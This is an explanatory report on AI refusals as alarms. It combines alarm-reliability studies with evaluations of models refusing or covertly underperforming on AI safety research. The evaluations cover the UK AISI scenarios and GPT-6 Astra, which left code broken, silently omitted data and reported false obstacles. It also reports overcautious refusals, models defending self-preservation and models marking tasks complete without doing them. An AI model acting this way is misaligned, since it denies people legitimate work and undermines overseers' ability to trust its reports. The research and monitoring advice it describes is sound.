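Students with the aid prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid. They were even slower than students without an aid, who took 0.91 seconds in the corresponding trials. They still agreed with 93% of true alarms. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students checked the gauge before they responded. Even so, the students agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

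Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer's argument predicts. When the miss-prone aid announced a failure, the students using it responded as fast as those with the perfect aid.

However, false alarms also reduced reliance. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its silence always meant that the gauge was in range, and the students could have given all their attention to the joystick. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick errors in the seconds before any failure or alarm. Students with this aid did worse than those with the perfect aid or no aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge.

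Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations. A false alarm is easy to notice and often annoying, so people may conclude that the whole device is unreliable without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. The frequent announcements may also have distracted the students, or the students may have watched the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm.

If people react to refusals in the same way, an over-cautious model's needless refusals would reduce operators' trust in its answers as well as in its refusals. After dozens of needless refusals, an operator may no longer be reassured when a cautious model accepts a task, and may start rechecking the accepted work too.

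The evidence for this wider effect is mixed. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked people's eyes while they flew a simulated drone. Misses drew their gaze away from a surveillance task, while false alarms made them slower to look at the system the alarm was about, as Meyer's distinction predicts. Manzey and colleagues also found no clear sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, students in the three groups where silence was most trustworthy all relied on it, despite large differences in the number of false alarms. They acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to detect such an effect.

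Their results do suggest that misses quickly reduce people's reliance on an alarm's silence. In the second experiment, when silence was right 98% of the time, the students inspected almost none of the unflagged containers. When it was right 93% of the time, they inspected about 40%. With the additional task in the fourth experiment, the corresponding figure was only about 9%. An operator who learns that a model has helped with a few hazardous requests might similarly begin to check its ordinary output, if there is time.

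### The 70% figure

A widely quoted estimate is that a warning system must be 70% reliable to be worth having. It comes from a 2007 review in which Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people doing a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, and fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

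*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with a stricter method. It used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each difference, whereas the earlier review had recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant. The line crossed at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, contained any results in which an aid made performance worse, and without them the data would have no crossing point. One of the two was the published version of the joystick experiment.

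"Reliability" here means the share of all cases that the aid judged correctly, including harmless cases in which it gave no alarm. It can therefore differ greatly from the predictive value. Rein and colleagues found no statistically significant link between an aid's predictive value and whether it helped. In one of the studies they collected, an aid helped people search a display even though only 23% of its alarms were true.

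The reliability figure also depends on which harmless cases the analyst counts. Rein and colleagues calculated the reliability of software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. It was above their confidence interval of 39% to 72% when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the software had correctly not flagged, and below the interval when they excluded those pairs.

The same thing would happen with a language model. With a hit rate of 95%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a base rate of 1%, a model classifies 95% of all requests correctly, far above the 70% figure. If an analyst leaves out the harmless requests that the model answered, it classifies only 16% of the rest correctly. The 70% figure is not a minimum for the share of refusals that must be genuine, and nobody has measured such a minimum.

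The broader finding that more accurate aids tend to help more has firmer support. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that people detected signals better with an aid that was 85% or 96% reliable than on their own. They also note that people with such aids fell well short of the best possible performance in recent studies, so people who receive an accurate warning may still not use it well.

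### Air-traffic and weather warnings

Professionals who receive many false alarms at work do not always respond as the students did. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from five air-traffic facilities. The alerts had warned controllers of aircraft coming too close together, and 47% of them were false. At facilities with more false alerts, the researchers found no increase in true alerts that controllers ignored or answered late, or in the number of aircraft that actually came too close.

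They also found that controllers had often acted before the alert appeared. Controllers watch the same aircraft on a radar display, so they may see a problem before an alert appears, and checking an alert may take only a glance. This fits the experiments of Manzey and colleagues, in which people who could check an alarm seldom ignored it. It also limits what the field study can show about trust, because a controller who turns an aircraft because of the radar display would do so even with no trust in the alerts.

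The controllers also had professional training, and a real collision would kill people, whereas a student who missed a bad container lost two points. Nobody assigned false-alert rates to the facilities at random, so a facility with many false alerts may have busier airspace, or more experienced staff who make up for the poor alerts. With only five facilities, the study could also have missed a modest crying-wolf effect.

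Estimates of how many alerts are needless vary widely. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the share at 62% for conflict alerts in facilities that handle aircraft en route, and at 91% for warnings there that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, which assumes that controllers respond whenever an alert matters, so the estimates cannot show whether controllers ignore alerts that matter. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) instead used expert review of the 315 short-term conflict alerts that a system covering upper airspace in West Africa generated over 11 months. The reviewers judged 313 of them false, so fewer than 1% were genuine, a much lower share than in any of the laboratory experiments.

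For the general public, the evidence points the other way. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, states that warnings for hazards with a high share of false alarms have become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance. A householder who hears a storm warning usually can't check it the way a controller checks a radar display, and waiting until the danger is visible may leave too little time to act. One would expect controllers and householders to respond differently if the chance to check a warning matters most, but they differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that it does.

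### How far the analogy with refusals goes

In the simulated plant, ignoring an alarm took no effort, since the student carried on with the arithmetic and the container went through. When an AI refuses, however, an operator who does nothing complies by default, because the work stays stopped until the operator acts to get past the refusal. An operator with a deadline also has a strong motive to get past it, which the students did not have.

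A crying-wolf effect would therefore probably lead operators to work around refusals. They might routinely reword every refused request, write a script that restarts any stopped session, or move the work to a model that refuses less. Some of these responses are worse than ignoring a single alarm, because an operator who does that may still heed the next one. A restart script overrides all later refusals in advance, including those that warn of a real hazard. Rewording can be more useful, but only if the operator treats a second refusal as information instead of trying a third wording.

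Unlike a buzzer, a refusal also usually comes with reasons. If it includes a suspicious line from a file, the operator is much like the students who could inspect a container, and the experiments give some reason to expect the operator to look. An operator who gets a refusal based on suspicion about the user's purpose is closer to the students who could not check.

The match is imperfect even in the favourable case, because an inspection in the simulated plant always showed whether an alarm was true, while a model's stated reason can be wrong when the hazard is real. A well-written reason might also persuade an operator to accept a false refusal. Experiments with tones and lights can't show how often that would happen, because their alarms came without reasons.

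Participants in these experiments also got feedback that an operator of an AI model seldom has. In the joystick experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to tell the students whether they had responded correctly. Manzey and colleagues told their participants exactly how many alarms were true. Without such feedback, the operator has to judge refusals by general impression, and could easily underestimate how often the hazard is real. A refusal looks like a false alarm if the operator overrides it and nothing bad happens, but if the operator accepts it and drops the request, nobody may ever find out whether the hazard was real. An operator who keeps a record of investigated refusals and their outcomes would at least have a figure to work from.

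Several practical suggestions from the alarm research could apply to refusals, although they would need testing in that setting. Manzey and colleagues recommend binding instructions to respond to every alarm when people cannot check it and a miss would be far worse than a needless response. Airlines already give pilots such instructions for collision-avoidance warnings. A laboratory could similarly require a named person to review every refusal that concerns dangerous pathogens, so that a busy researcher does not have to decide each time whether to take it seriously. Manzey and colleagues also point to systems that indicate how likely a hazard is, which have helped people make better decisions when they had no other information. A model could indicate this likelihood when it refuses, but that would help only if its estimates were accurate.

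Operators who want staff to check refusals also have to give them time to do it. An employee who reviews refusals between other urgent jobs resembles the students in the fourth experiment, who could check any alarm in about eight seconds but ignored most alarms when only one in ten was true.

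## Simulated research work: open and hidden refusals by AI assistants

Unlike a buzzer in a simulated plant, which either sounds or stays silent, an AI agent can also react to something in its task by quietly doing less. Staff then see no refusal, so giving them more time to check refusals doesn't help. Researchers study open and covert refusals under controlled conditions by giving models realistic jobs in invented settings. In two studies published in 2026, the job was research on AI itself, where a refusal may reveal more about the model than about the task.

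### An invented job at Anthropic

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 ("Opus 4.5 Preview").

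A second model, the evaluator, simulated the workplace from a written scenario. It wrote the user's messages and made up a plausible result whenever the tested model opened a file or ran a program. The tested model had tools like those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its instructions described it as an internal assistant at Anthropic. In every scenario, its task was to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model.

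The researchers built each scenario from four factors. The first was the research motivation, or the aim of the work. Some aims were safety-relevant, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves or to report suspected wrongdoing without good cause, while others were general, such as improving a model's mathematics. The second was the research activity, or method, such as writing training data or summarising experiments. The third was replacement threat, which was present if the model under study was the tested model itself. The fourth was autonomy, meaning whether the tested model worked alone or helped a user interactively.

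They combined these factors into five main sets of scenarios. In some sets, they also removed an instruction telling the evaluator to look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

| Set of scenarios | Aim of the research | Model under study | Evaluator told to find misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Safety-relevant | The tested model | Yes |
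| Safety research, no threat | Safety-relevant | Another model | Yes |
| General research | General | The tested model | Yes |
| General research, no pressure | General | The tested model | No |
| General research, no pressure, no threat | General | Another model | No |

### Which factors changed the refusals

Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the safety-relevant tasks but refused the general ones much less. Opus 4.1 refused far less than either, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-relevant aims because earlier versions of Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 had reacted unusually to them, so both models would probably refuse a typical sample of safety research less often.

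In comparisons between sets that differed in one respect, changing the aim from safety-relevant to general made the largest difference. Removing the replacement threat did not change the total number of refusals with either kind of aim. Refusal rates varied between activities without a clear pattern. Autonomous work, which the researchers tried only with the safety-relevant aims, had no consistent effect.

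Without pressure on the evaluator, Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer general tasks, while Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly more. The researchers had noticed that an evaluator under pressure sometimes made a harmless task look worse. For example, it turned a mathematics project into one on training models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and models sometimes refused that version. Some refusals of "general research" were therefore reactions to something the evaluator had added.

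Opus 4.5 Preview refused less often when it was allowed to reason in writing before it answered. In some of these records, the model considered refusing, then concluded that it was overthinking the wider implications and did the task. Sonnet 4.5 refused about as often with reasoning as without it.

The evaluator could also rewind a conversation and try again, which it often did after a refusal. Suppose a model refuses twice and complies on the third attempt. Its refusal rate is 67% averaged over the attempts, 100% if any refusal counts, and zero if only the last attempt counts. Souly and colleagues kept these measures separate, and anyone comparing their rates with another study's needs to know which measure that study used.

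When the models worked alone, they had a tool for reporting that a task was complete. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. A company whose software checks only for that report would record a refused job as finished. If a model stopped without using the tool, the evaluator sent an automatic message asking it to continue. After two or three of these messages, which contained no new information about the task, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and complied. An operator whose script restarts stopped sessions could therefore get a model to comply without learning whether its refusal was right.

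### A dangerous task, a misreading or a preference

A manager at an AI company could read such a refusal in three ways. The task might be dangerous. The model might have mistaken legitimate research for something harmful. Or training might have given the model a stable preference about how AI systems should behave.

The models' explanations support all three readings. They sometimes objected that a system should not take part in its own training without human approval, which would be a reasonable safety concern. They sometimes considered a task too broad, declined to change production models or training data directly, and offered recommendations instead. When the research aim was relevant to safety, they often defended the behaviour the research was meant to reduce, for example by saying that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances and should remain.

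The experiment gives a reason to doubt the self-training explanation. If concern about self-training had decided many cases, the models should have refused less when the research was about another model, but overall they did not. They may have had several grounds for refusing and cited whichever fitted the scenario. The test is not conclusive, because the other model might still have replaced the tested one, and increases in refusals in some scenarios could have cancelled out decreases in others.

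The strong effect of the aim is harder to interpret, because a model would refuse research on self-preservation if it misread the work as harmful, but also if it had a preference for self-preservation. Reversing the aim would help to distinguish these explanations. If a model declines to make other systems less self-preserving but agrees to make them more so, it favours one outcome. If it declines both tasks, it is more likely to be reacting to the topic.

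Adding context is another way to tell these readings apart, and one of the institute's researchers unintentionally tested this during ordinary work. The researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use when they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 refused, citing the integrity of evaluations, but complied after the researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had misread the purpose of the work. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the file. A weakness of this check is that someone with bad intentions could write an equally persuasive file.

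In another case, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text that described the study's own scenarios, and said it did not want to assist with research involving deception. The researcher only wanted the text formatted, so the refusal was a false alarm about the request. Souly and colleagues call both cases rare and anecdotal, but the cases show that such refusals also happen outside the simulation.

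Even when a refusal is a false alarm about the task, the developer may learn from it that the model tends to protect AI autonomy, and could then investigate that tendency and change it by further training. Here the tendency was visible because the models objected openly. A laboratory manager who only wanted the training data written would have little use for that information and might switch to another model.

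Suspicion of a test may also have caused some of the refusals, since test cues can raise refusal rates. Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%.

### False alarms about sabotage

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A language model used as a grader flagged a small share of the runs. Human reviewers judged every flag in a sample of these to be false, mostly because the tested model had given a reasonable justification for a suboptimal choice.

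Souly and colleagues had no confirmed cases of sabotage, so they found the grader hard to tune, and nobody can calculate its hit rate. They add that a model might sabotage research only if it was very confident of escaping detection. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, the institute later found no unprompted sabotage in four newer Claude models either. But in other simulations, described by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, frontier models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

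A grader that reads one run at a time is also poorly suited to finding a model that does slightly less than it could on many tasks, with a plausible excuse each time. That requires comparing the runs with the same model's work on equivalent tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra's hidden refusals

OpenAI made such a comparison after its researchers had trouble with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report at length. On safety research, Astra had added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. OpenAI's monitoring software had not flagged most of these sessions as misbehaviour.

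*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates the first observations to 20 August 2026 and the report to 4 November. It says one researcher had spent days using Astra on a project to evaluate sabotage by models, and made no progress until switching to a different model.

OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. It used a hidden checklist to measure how much of each task each model completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety versions and 16% in the capability versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, showed essentially no gap.

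OpenAI then removed several kinds of run from the comparison, one after another. It could do this because Astra writes out its reasoning before and during its work, and OpenAI can read it.

| Runs included in the comparison | Gap between capability and safety versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
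| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Removing the open refusals shrank the six-point gap by only one point, so a count of refusals would have missed most of the problem. The gap shrank by nearly four points when OpenAI removed runs in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI treats this as an association. Doubts may have led Astra to do less, but they may also have been more common on tasks where it would have done badly anyway.

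The pairs don't show whether Astra was reacting to safety research itself or to its vocabulary. A version about safety research may contain more alarming words, such as "jailbreak" (a trick for getting round a model's restrictions) or "evade", and those words can trigger refusals of harmless requests. A third version, with equally alarming words but no connection to safety research, would distinguish between the two explanations.

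OpenAI published examples of this behaviour, eight of them according to the Russian business outlet Инк. In one, described by IT之家, Astra was working on an experiment that trained a model to evade monitoring. It judged that repairing a piece of code might help the experiment, so it left the code broken and did not tell the researcher why. In another, a researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

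Such cases also occurred when OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, for their daily work. Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related requests and 0.11% of capability requests. Open refusals were more common, at 1.63% and 0.56% respectively. If the two categories do not overlap, about 13% of the known refusals on safety work were hidden. The true share is probably higher, because most of the shortfall in the controlled test occurred without any stated decision.

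An operator would find it very hard to recognise a covert refusal in a single job. Astra left 84% of the checklist unfinished in the capability versions and 90% in the safety versions, so a missing item raises the odds that the task was a safety version by only about 7%. A tester would need about 490 independent checklist items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size by the usual statistical standard. The researcher whose project stalled had a quicker indication, because another model could do the same work.

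### Whether Astra underperformed deliberately

When OpenAI released Astra in September, the AI publication Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI. Williams was very worried that the model was "sandbagging/self-sabotaging on safety related tasks it doesn't like". Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, often to hide what a model can do.

Two months later, OpenAI said it had searched many reasoning records and found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release or strategically obstructing safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but does not rule out motives that never appeared in the records. Williams then offered a similar account, quoted by thezvi, in which the model may treat the tasks as suspect while avoiding an explicit refusal. This is compatible with the earlier worry,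 which was about tasks the model "doesn't like" and did not depend on the model having a long-term plan.

One of OpenAI's experiments supports the view that caution explains the gap. When the researchers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, to about nine points. This would be expected of an over-cautious model, but a model planning to obstruct safety research would have no obvious reason to respond that way. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggested that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to produce an open refusal. The small models trained by Lu and colleagues refused harmless lookalikes of toxic prompts for a similar reason, but did so openly.

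The failure to find a strategic motive is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it depends on what Astra writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform strategically in tests, the model could do so undetected. Transformer reports that OpenAI also warns in the system card, the technical document accompanying the release, that it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

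The dispute is partly about definitions. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* had defined covert actions as the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. The omitted export fits that definition because the record shows the decision to omit it, but much of the measured shortfall may not fit, because the record shows no decision behind it.

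An assistant's motive for secretly weakening its work matters more to the developer, who would need different remedies for a hidden aim and for misplaced caution, than to someone relying on the work. A roboticist who receives a weakened test will underestimate the risk by the same amount in either case. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help.

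### How training can turn open refusals into covert ones

OpenAI tracked the gap through Astra's training and found that it grew from near zero to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which automated graders score the model's attempts. OpenAI also found that one grader, in certain tests, scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion of the task. Training on such scores would push a model that hesitates over a task towards appearing to do it.

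OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the behaviour. It also examined a dataset of example answers from another stage of training. Models trained on this dataset became more likely to invent restrictions on their permissions and to stop work on safety grounds. The researchers calculated how the dataset changed the model's parameters. When they subtracted that change from the finished Astra, the gap disappeared. However, subtracting parameters is not a normal training method and may alter other behaviour too. Further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained the result.

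The general risk does not depend on which of these was responsible. Suppose a model is unwilling to do 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and its developer penalises open refusals without checking the quality of the work the model agrees to do. The figures below are invented.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusals | 80 | 20 |
| Covert refusals | 20 | 80 |
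| Refusal rate | 8% | 2% |
| Accepted tasks with work secretly left undone | 2.2% | 8.2% |

The refusal rate falls by three-quarters even though the model is unwilling as often as before. If 40% of the tasks in each group involve a real hazard, the operator now receives eight true warnings instead of 32. The predictive value of a refusal is still 40%, so an operator who investigates every refusal would find the same share justified as before and have no reason to suspect a change.

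OpenAI's *Safety overview* claimed that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. That may well be true of the requests OpenAI tested. But the number of unnecessary refusals can fall because a model has become more willing to help or because it has become less open about its reluctance, and only checking the completed work can distinguish the two. The same applies to GPT-5's low refusal rate in the institute's scenarios, where the researchers looked for sabotage but did not compare the quality of its work on matched tasks.

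A developer can reduce the risk by scoring the work itself against a hidden checklist and by ranking an open refusal above a hidden one. Penalizing refusals to make them more informative signals requires the same safeguard, because a model can avoid a penalty that applies only to open refusals by refusing covertly.

Operators cannot change the scores, but they can give a sample of jobs to a second model and compare the results, or require the agent to list everything it left undone. They would need to check that list against the files. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both later models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

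## Logs from deployed systems and the refusal rate as a monitoring metric

Logs of deployed systems record what people asked for in their own work, rather than requests that researchers chose for tests and simulated jobs, so they can show which requests a model refuses in ordinary use. But requests in a log aren't labelled as hazardous or safe. An operator who finds that a model refused 6% of last month's requests can't tell from that number how many of the refusals involved a hazard.

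### A competition in which every request was legitimate

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by analysing 2,390 single-message exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. The students had permission for everything they were doing, so every refusal was a false alarm about the user's purpose.

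The models failed to help with 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and none for log analysis.

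Campbell and colleagues also searched the requests for eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one and 11.2% of the rest. These percentages imply that only about one request in twenty contained a listed word, so something else triggered roughly 250 of the 291 refusals. The study's attempts to predict refusals support this. Given one refused and one answered request, a classifier that used only the listed words and claims of authorisation picked out the refused one 57% of the time, little better than guessing, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request did so 83% of the time. Operators therefore can't prevent most such refusals by telling staff to avoid a few words.

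The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, for example by writing that they were on the defending "blue team", and 11.6% of requests without such a claim. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell and colleagues (2026) suggest that the models had learned to associate these claims with people who use them as a pretext. When the researchers removed the claims from these requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. A second run of the unchanged requests would make that comparison firmer, because a model sometimes answers on a second attempt. The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these. Describing an attack already under way seemed to make the models slightly more willing to help.

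The 12.2% comes from a phrase search and includes vague answers as well as outright refusals. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which might well appear in a helpful report on a suspicious file. Three of the researchers read 200 responses and counted 35% as refusals, while the search had flagged 50%. They conclude that their rates are upper bounds. However, their agreement figures imply that the search also missed five refusals among the 100 responses it had not flagged. If the search made both kinds of error at the same rates in the full record, the errors nearly cancel and the true rate is still about 12%. The breakdown by task is less reliable, because phrases like "potentially malicious" are probably more common in answers about malware.

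Since no attackers used the models in this record, it gives a false-alarm rate but no hit rate, and so no likelihood ratio.

### What users do after a refusal

Logs can also show some of the harm from needless refusals. Comparing refused users with answered ones would be misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does. Kireyev (2026), in *Refusal Aversion in the Wild* (*RAW*), avoids this problem by using the randomness in a model's output. In one log, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon plot, and GPT-4 Turbo refused nine and answered one. Because the requests were worded identically, chance largely decided which user got the answer.

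Kireyev applied this idea to public conversation logs covering 15 models. For each conversation, a statistical model used the opening request to estimate how likely the AI was to refuse and how likely the user was to write again. The method then compared users who were refused with users who sent similar requests and received an answer. This adjustment made a large difference for some models. Among Koala-13b users, it reduced the gap in continued use from 21 percentage points to about 3.

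Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no distinguishable effect. The largest estimate, 17.4 points for the first version of GPT-4, has a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 28.3. The method assumes that nothing outside the request's text and risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next move. In six of the thirteen, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. The logs come from free research sites, whose users may be more persistent than a company's customers.

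After a refusal, 58% of the follow-up messages that contained text repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into answering. After an answer, only 6.5% of follow-ups used such tactics. A user's response to a refusal can therefore add to the evidence from the refusal itself, although an honest user with a deadline will also try again. In one log of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check it often produced the content it had just refused.

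### Refusals sold as security alerts

At least two security companies sell software that turns refusals into alerts. Pearcy (2025), in *Enhancing AI Security with HiddenLayer’s Refusal Detection*, describes a language model that detects refusals in another model's output and can alert a security team or block the user. The refusals it detects include those that follow from the customer's own instructions, such as a ban on revealing personal data. HiddenLayer calls this a "high-accuracy" warning system. Tenable (2026) announced a similar product and called a refusal a "high-fidelity" signal of attacks and of employees misusing a company's AI tools.

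Neither announcement gives a false-alarm rate. Tenable says its researchers tested models with thousands of risky prompts that they expected the models to refuse. Such a test doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless prompts. Tenable does screen out "cannot" refusals, such as a text model declining to make a video. This removes one kind of false alarm, but not the kind the students encountered.

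The competition figures give a rough idea of how such alerts might perform in a security department. If the model refuses 12.2% of the staff's legitimate requests and 95% of hostile ones, and one request in a thousand is hostile, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine. The product may do better, because Tenable combines refusals with its analysis of the user's messages and the agent's actions, and an employee who triggers refusals on several unrelated topics is more suspicious than one who triggers a single refusal. A buyer could find out by running the product on its own traffic for a week and having someone read the conversations behind a sample of alerts.

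### Why the same refusal rate can mean opposite things

Many operators will look at the refusal rate itself, since it needs no labels and is easy to plot. It combines the three quantities that determine what a refusal is worth:

refusal rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

In the competition, the base rate was zero, so the refusal rate equalled the false-alarm rate. In most workplaces, the refusal rate reflects both hits and false alarms. The table starts from a model with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and changes one quantity at a time.

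| | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Refusal rate | Share of refusals that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 95% | 5% | 5.9% | 16% |
| Hazardous requests triple | 3% | 95% | 5% | 7.7% | 37% |
| An update makes the model refuse more harmless work | 1% | 95% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 12% |
| An update makes the model miss half of the hazards | 1% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 9% |

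The refusal rate rises from 5.9% to 7.7% in both middle rows. Each refusal deserves more attention than before if hazardous requests have tripled, which may mean the operator is facing an attack, and less if the model has started refusing more harmless requests. An operator who sees only the total refusal rate might investigate users because of a software update, or blame the vendor during an attack.

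In the last row, the model has lost nearly half of its ability to detect hazards, but the refusal rate has fallen by less than half a point. Week-to-week variation would easily hide a drop that small. When hazards are rare, the refusal rate mostly measures false alarms and barely reflects misses. It doesn't count covert refusals.

The refusal rate also depends on the mix of harmless work. At the competition's rates, a team that spends 10% of its requests on system hardening and the rest on log analysis would have a refusal rate of about 4%. If hardening rose to half of the requests, the rate would be about 22%, with the same model and no hazardous requests.

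In a pool of conversations from Kireyev's data with at least some sign of risk, one dated version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, although its version name and randomness settings stayed the same. A statistical model that predicted refusals from each request's text and risk score hardly improved when the date was added. This suggests that the rise came from a change in the requests rather than in GPT-4 Turbo.

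### Running the same requests again

An operator can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the traffic by submitting a probe set, a fixed collection of harmful and harmless requests, on a schedule. Because the requests stay the same, any change in the results beyond random variation must come from the model or from whatever surrounds it, such as the provider's filters or the operator's standing instructions.

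Suppose that the refusal rate in live traffic rises from 5.9% to 7.7%. If the model still refuses 95% of the harmful probes and 5% of the harmless ones, it has probably not changed, and the operator should look at the traffic. If it now refuses 6.8% of the harmless probes, the update explains the whole rise. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of how common hazards are:

base rate = (refusal rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

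The unchanged model's refusal rate of 7.7% gives (7.7 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 3%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

When hazards are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimated base rate a lot. If the true false-alarm rate is 5% but the probe set gives 6%, the estimate drops from 3% to 1.9%. At the original refusal rate of 5.9%, the same error puts the estimate slightly below zero. Harmless probes that are harder than the company's ordinary work would cause this error, so a public benchmark of alarming-looking requests is a poor choice. It is better to draw the harmless probes from the company's own past requests after someone has checked those requests.

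The estimate also becomes useless if the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate. With the 90-point difference used here, a one-point error in the overall refusal rate shifts the estimated base rate by 1.1 points. For Kimi K2.6, whose refusal rates for dual-use and benign biology prompts were less than four points apart, the same error would shift it by 26 points.

A probe set has to be fairly large. An operator who used fresh requests for each run would need about 2,700 harmless ones per run to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.8%. An operator who reused the same requests would need fewer, since most of them will get the same response before and after an update. If the update changed the outcome for 3% of the requests, about 700 would be enough.

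Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a public monitoring system called AI Watchman. Every two weeks it prompts several models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. The researchers fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. Nearly all the pages are harmless, so the system in effect tracks false refusals.

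Dai and colleagues detected changes that the companies had not announced. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's rate did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20%. Both subjects were in the news, but Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause. A probe set shows that something has changed on the provider's side, but it seldom shows why. The percentages also rest on no more than about ten pages per topic, and the 20% for abortion was two pages.

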